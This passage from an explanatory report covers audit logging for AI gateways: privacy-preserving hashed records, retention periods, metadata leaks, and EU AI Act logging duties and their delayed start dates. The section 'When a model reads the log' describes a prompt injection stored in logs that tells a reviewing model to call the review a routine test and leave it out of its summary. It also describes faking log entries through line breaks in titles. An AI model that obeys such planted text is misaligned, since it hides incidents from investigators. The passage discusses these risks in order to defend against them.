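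The separation also makes deletion possible. Lin warns that a permanent log of every full prompt can conflict with duties to minimise and delete personal data. If the chain contains only hashes and references, the company can delete a text without changing any entry. It can also give each record its own encryption and hash keys and destroy both when the retention period ends. Any encrypted copies left in backups or elsewhere are then unreadable, and nobody can test guesses about the text against the old hash.

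*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) cites work by Chen showing that routing metadata can expose sensitive topics even when prompt logging is off. At the billing company, if the sick-leave program used an employee's name as the cost label for a call, the record would reveal that the employee had a case. Error messages and guardrail explanations can also contain the text that caused them. API7 warns that usage records from older versions of AISIX can include secrets copied by custom guardrail scripts, and that upgrading does not remove those secrets from old records. A guardrail should log the type and number of matches but not the matched text.

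A provider's promise not to keep prompts covers only that provider. *Privacy Preference Controls* points out that a relay may keep its own logs. OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards calls to many providers, makes storing prompts and answers optional but keeps metadata about each request. A company with a short retention period therefore needs a list of every service on the path, including outside guardrails that receive the text.

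The retention period for the text depends on how long faults take to surface. If the company deleted prompts after 30 days, the investigator in March could confirm which model approved the change, and under which instructions, but might never learn why. Keeping prompts for six months would cover this case. The sick-leave summaries may justify a much shorter period because they cannot trigger payments.

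### When a model reads the log

Companies increasingly use models to search logs and summarise incidents. If the logs store prompts, they include whatever the attacker wrote, so an injection that failed against the reviewing model can later reach a different one. The injection could contain instructions to describe the review as a routine test and leave it out of the summary. Removing the prompts from the logs leaves some risk, because metadata often includes file names, branch names and titles, which authors also choose.

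A model that reads the whole log handles untrusted text and has access to every tenant's data. Under Meta's Rule of Two, it should therefore be unable to change anything or communicate externally. It should work on a copy of the log, with no network access, and the program that displays its answer should not load images or links. Restricting the model to one tenant's records would also limit what it could reveal if hijacked.

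An ordinary program can answer exact questions without a model. It can count approvals without a completed guardrail check or list merges without an outcome, and text in a title has no effect on the result. A model is more useful for explaining a small set of records that the program has selected, and the investigator should check its explanation against the original entries.

If a log puts each entry on a new line and copies titles without escaping them, an attacker could also fake an entry by putting a line break in a title. Writing entries as JSON with a standard library prevents this, because the library writes the line break as `\n`.

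### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems. These rules would apply to the model that scores job applications, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. They would not normally apply to a code reviewer for a billing program, so two tenants of the same gateway can have different legal duties.

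Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use.

Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must record when each use started and ended, the database they searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute points out that the Act does not specify which data other systems must record. The fields in the refund example would cover much of what Article 12 requires for the CV scorer, but the company would have to decide which events indicate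 a risk. A sudden change in the scores of one group of applicants would be an obvious one to include.

Article 19 of the Act requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires otherwise. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name, which is not necessarily the company that supplies the model. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system. If the billing company built its own CV scorer on a bought model, it would probably be both a provider and a deployer.

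Some guides give longer periods. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack* mentions ten years for high-risk systems, but this looks like a mix-up with Article 18, which sets ten years for technical documentation.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for Annex III systems and notes that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include all three articles. For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028.

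ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging in AI systems, may eventually supply the missing detail. It was still a draft in 2025, so a company should check for a final version before building to it. A legal presumption that a system complies with the Act requires a harmonised European standard whose reference the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, so even a final ISO standard would not create that presumption by itself.
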